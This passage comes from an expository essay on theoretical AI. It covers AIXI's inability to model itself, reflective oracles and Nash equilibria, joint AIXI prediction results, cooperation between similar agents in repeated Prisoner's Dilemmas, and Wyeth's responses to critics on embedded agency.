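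AIXI therefore has no guarantee of learning to predict a world with another AIXI in it. The usual convergence theorem requires the mixture to give some weight to the true hypothesis, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't work, because adding one player's strategy to the other's list may change the other's best strategy, which leaves the first player's list out of date. The set of hypotheses must already contain the agents who reason with it.

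### Reflective oracles

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, like the aliens' box in Dai's story. That box would not help here, because in general it can't predict machines that use the box themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different device. Given a machine and a number p, it answers whether the machine returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The machine may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

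That last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows either answer.

Matching Pennies is an example with two players. Each shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. If two deterministic players could predict each other perfectly, they would have no consistent way to play, because whoever was about to lose would switch. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, neither program would ever finish.

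With a reflective oracle, let p be the probability that the first player shows heads and q the probability that the second does. The first player does better with heads if q is above 1/2, so in effect it asks the oracle about that and shows heads if the answer is yes. The second player shows heads if the oracle tells it that p is below 1/2. The possibilities are:

- If q is above 1/2, the first player always shows heads. The second then always shows tails, so q is 0, which is a contradiction.
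- If q is below 1/2, the first player always shows tails. The second then always shows heads, so q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the second player must be getting random answers, which the oracle may give only if p is also exactly 1/2.

So both players show heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and conversely that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Each player here is an ordinary part of the environment, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world.

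The converse also reveals a weakness, which is that much of the coordination comes from the oracle the players share. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. With one oracle both keep left, and with another both keep right. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which Hutter and Wyeth wrote with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, describes this shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify.

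In 2015 MIRI researchers built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to such an oracle. This agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain other agents like it. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. A computer can therefore approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that eventually settle, and no one has shown this for the original AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness".

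Still, an agent of this kind would not win the game that Yudkowsky proposed in 2003, a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Unlike AIXI, it can represent the copy, but it evaluates each action as if changing its own output would leave the copy's output unchanged. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting is then always better by 1, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

### Joint AIXI

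A much simpler idea is to apply the universal prior to the whole record of actions and observations. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside. In this version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, programs have to predict the actions too, so an action is evidence about which program is right. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth (2025), announcing the paper on LessWrong, reported looking for a solid formal proof that it would and finding none.

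The reason to expect failure is the computability gap again. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so the true record of its life isn't one of its hypotheses. Since the usual theorems give no useful information about such a sequence of actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They adapt earlier results on predicting selected bits of a sequence, and arrive at the following:

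1. There is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, and yet the universal prior's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.
2. Take an environment that simply gives the agent a reward equal to its last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint predictor gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number.
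3. Now rescale the joint predictor so that its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1. In any deterministic, lower semicomputable environment that never stops responding, its probability for the correct next observation converges to 1, whatever the actions are.

A child could spot the pattern in the first result, so the failure looks bad. The second result shows that the joint predictor's total log loss grows without limit in nearly the simplest possible environment, while AIXI's stays bounded.

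But the third result also shows that the predictor in the copying example learns the pattern but keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending. Before rescaling, the prior leaves some probability for the sequence to end. If, for example, it gives 0.7 to the correct bit, 0.0001 to the wrong one and the rest to the sequence ending, rescaling raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.9999. Since rescaling fixes the failure in the copying example, the missing probability can't have gone to the wrong bit.

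The long-standing assumption was therefore partly right. Without rescaling, the simple repair has no guarantee like AIXI's that holds for every sequence of actions. But it can fail only on uncomputable sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. With rescaling, it learns deterministic environments, though the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

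### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, combine joint prediction with a set of hypotheses wide enough to contain the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. To avoid the computability gap, they use either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its mixture can query. They prove that such a predictor exists.

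These agents use evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. This matters when other agents are similar. If two AI systems come from the same base model, one's choice is evidence about what the other will do, even though neither choice causes the other.

Their main theorem about behaviour concerns games repeated forever, in which players see each other's moves and know their own rewards. If each agent gives some weight to the true universe, including itself, and a positive probability to every possible history, the agents' play comes arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, counting its action as evidence. Those beliefs match what actually happens, but may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

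Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of this sort in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues work out which one identical agents reach when each cares only about the current round. Each agent gives a prior probability α to the other being an exact copy. The rest of its prior treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the same pool. Defecting scores 1 point more than cooperating against an independent player but 1 point less against a copy, so the agent cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that it faces a copy.

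At first it may not be that sure, and both agents defect. But every matching move is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a strategy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. Seeing two independent players do this has probability m², while seeing two copies do it has probability m. The odds in favour of a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m, and the agents switch to cooperation when

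α > m/(1 + m).

Suppose 5 per cent of the pool always defects, and half of the remaining strategies drop out with each round of defection. After four rounds m is about 0.109. If α is 10 per cent, the probability of facing a copy has risen from 10 to just over 50 per cent, so the agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But m never falls below 0.05, so if α is 4 per cent, the probability never reaches 50 per cent and two identical agents defect forever.

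This makes the size of α decisive. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always links an agent's own strategy to its environment to some degree, since a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. They argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. That is true of any one pair, but there are far more pairs of different agents, and α depends on the total weight of each group. The agents' behaviour also depends on the weight given to strategies that always defect, and "always defect" is a very short program. Both quantities depend on the choice of universal machine, so the argument makes cooperation plausible without showing that every universal prior leads to it.

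The results are weaker outside simple repeated games. When agents can't see everything and have to learn what their rewards are, one of them may get stuck like Leike and Hutter's agent, which never tried anything new because it expected that doing so would lead to "hell", a state with no reward.

### Wyeth's defence of AIXI

Wyeth, one of Hutter's doctoral students, has also defended AIXI more generally. The LessWrong post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* was first called "rebuttals", which Wyeth came to regard as "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth now thinks that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly what goes wrong. Wyeth expected a small change to AIXI to fix or at least patch its problems with being part of the world. People believed for thousands of years that mind and body were separate, and they still discovered neuroscience. The standard way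 of training language models also does nothing to teach them that they are part of the world.

In the post, Wyeth dismisses Soares's game in which another robot inspects the agent's memory, comparing it to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. As itaibn0 had already argued, people can't rewrite their own brains at will. At best they could choose what to think about, and an AI could do the same if its thoughts were counted among its actions. This is a fair reply to the claim that the game exposes a special weakness of AIXI, but software is much easier to inspect than a brain.

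One commenter objected that AIXI can't exist, so any theorem about a computable approximation would apply only to that approximation, and extending the result to others would require further theorems. Wyeth agreed that the post should address this. Another commenter thought the post had skipped the most important case of self-improvement, in which AI systems about as capable as human engineers work together on their successors. Wyeth thought this process would go much better if people had first built human-level agents with the right goals.

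Wyeth (July 2025) conceded more to the critics in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, accepting that MIRI "had a point" about joint prediction without an oracle. The post proposes combining the two repairs in an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and observations together. The agent plans only one step ahead and doesn't assume that it will control its later actions.

An example from the post, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, shows why that matters. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its future actions but doesn't predict them. The new agent can learn from its record that it misbehaves there, and stay out.

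An agent that does not assume it will act well later can pass up a better option. Suppose it can stay on an island worth 5 or swim to one worth 10. It swims very well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink, which is worth 0. If it thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will choose to swim, jumping is worth 4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes it will choose well later. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would do nearly as well as one that plans everything in advance, but later found a gap in the proof and marked the theorem as broken.

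The work has continued. Wyeth published *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* in March 2026, announced an organisation called AIXI Labs in July, and posted an algorithm for mixing computable predictors in August. The "newest links" tag on the writer Gwern's website lists a 2026 paper by Kusum, *Solomonoff Induction With Reflective Oracles*.

### What the theorems settle

Bensinger's narrowest claim in 2014 was that AIXI is not in its own hypothesis space. That claim is now a theorem, as is its consequence that the usual guarantee does not cover a world with two AIXIs.

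His suggestion that the field might need an entirely new approach looks too strong, because reflective AIXI still averages over machines and gives simple ones more weight. Reflective AIXI also counts against the view that such a reasoner must be bigger than its world, since it can be part of a world that is as hard to compute as the reasoner itself. But that world must also contain the oracle, and nobody has any reason to think that ours does.

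The theorems do not address other claims from 2014. Each of these agents receives a record in which its own actions and observations are already labelled. No theorem shows how the agent could work out which chip in the world produces that record, which is what a bridge hypothesis was meant to do. The theorems also do not show whether an agent would avoid the anvil before it had seen one fall, because they concern predictions that improve as data arrive.

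Soares's example of the robot that gives itself away by heating up also still holds in part. Wyeth thinks it a poor example, because an approximation of AIXI would soon notice that it gets hot in such situations. But an agent could notice the heat and still not be able to decide that a calculation isn't worth doing. Reflective oracles don't model that decision, because the agent gets their answers without computing anything. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal with the problem directly, since an agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or scratch paper.
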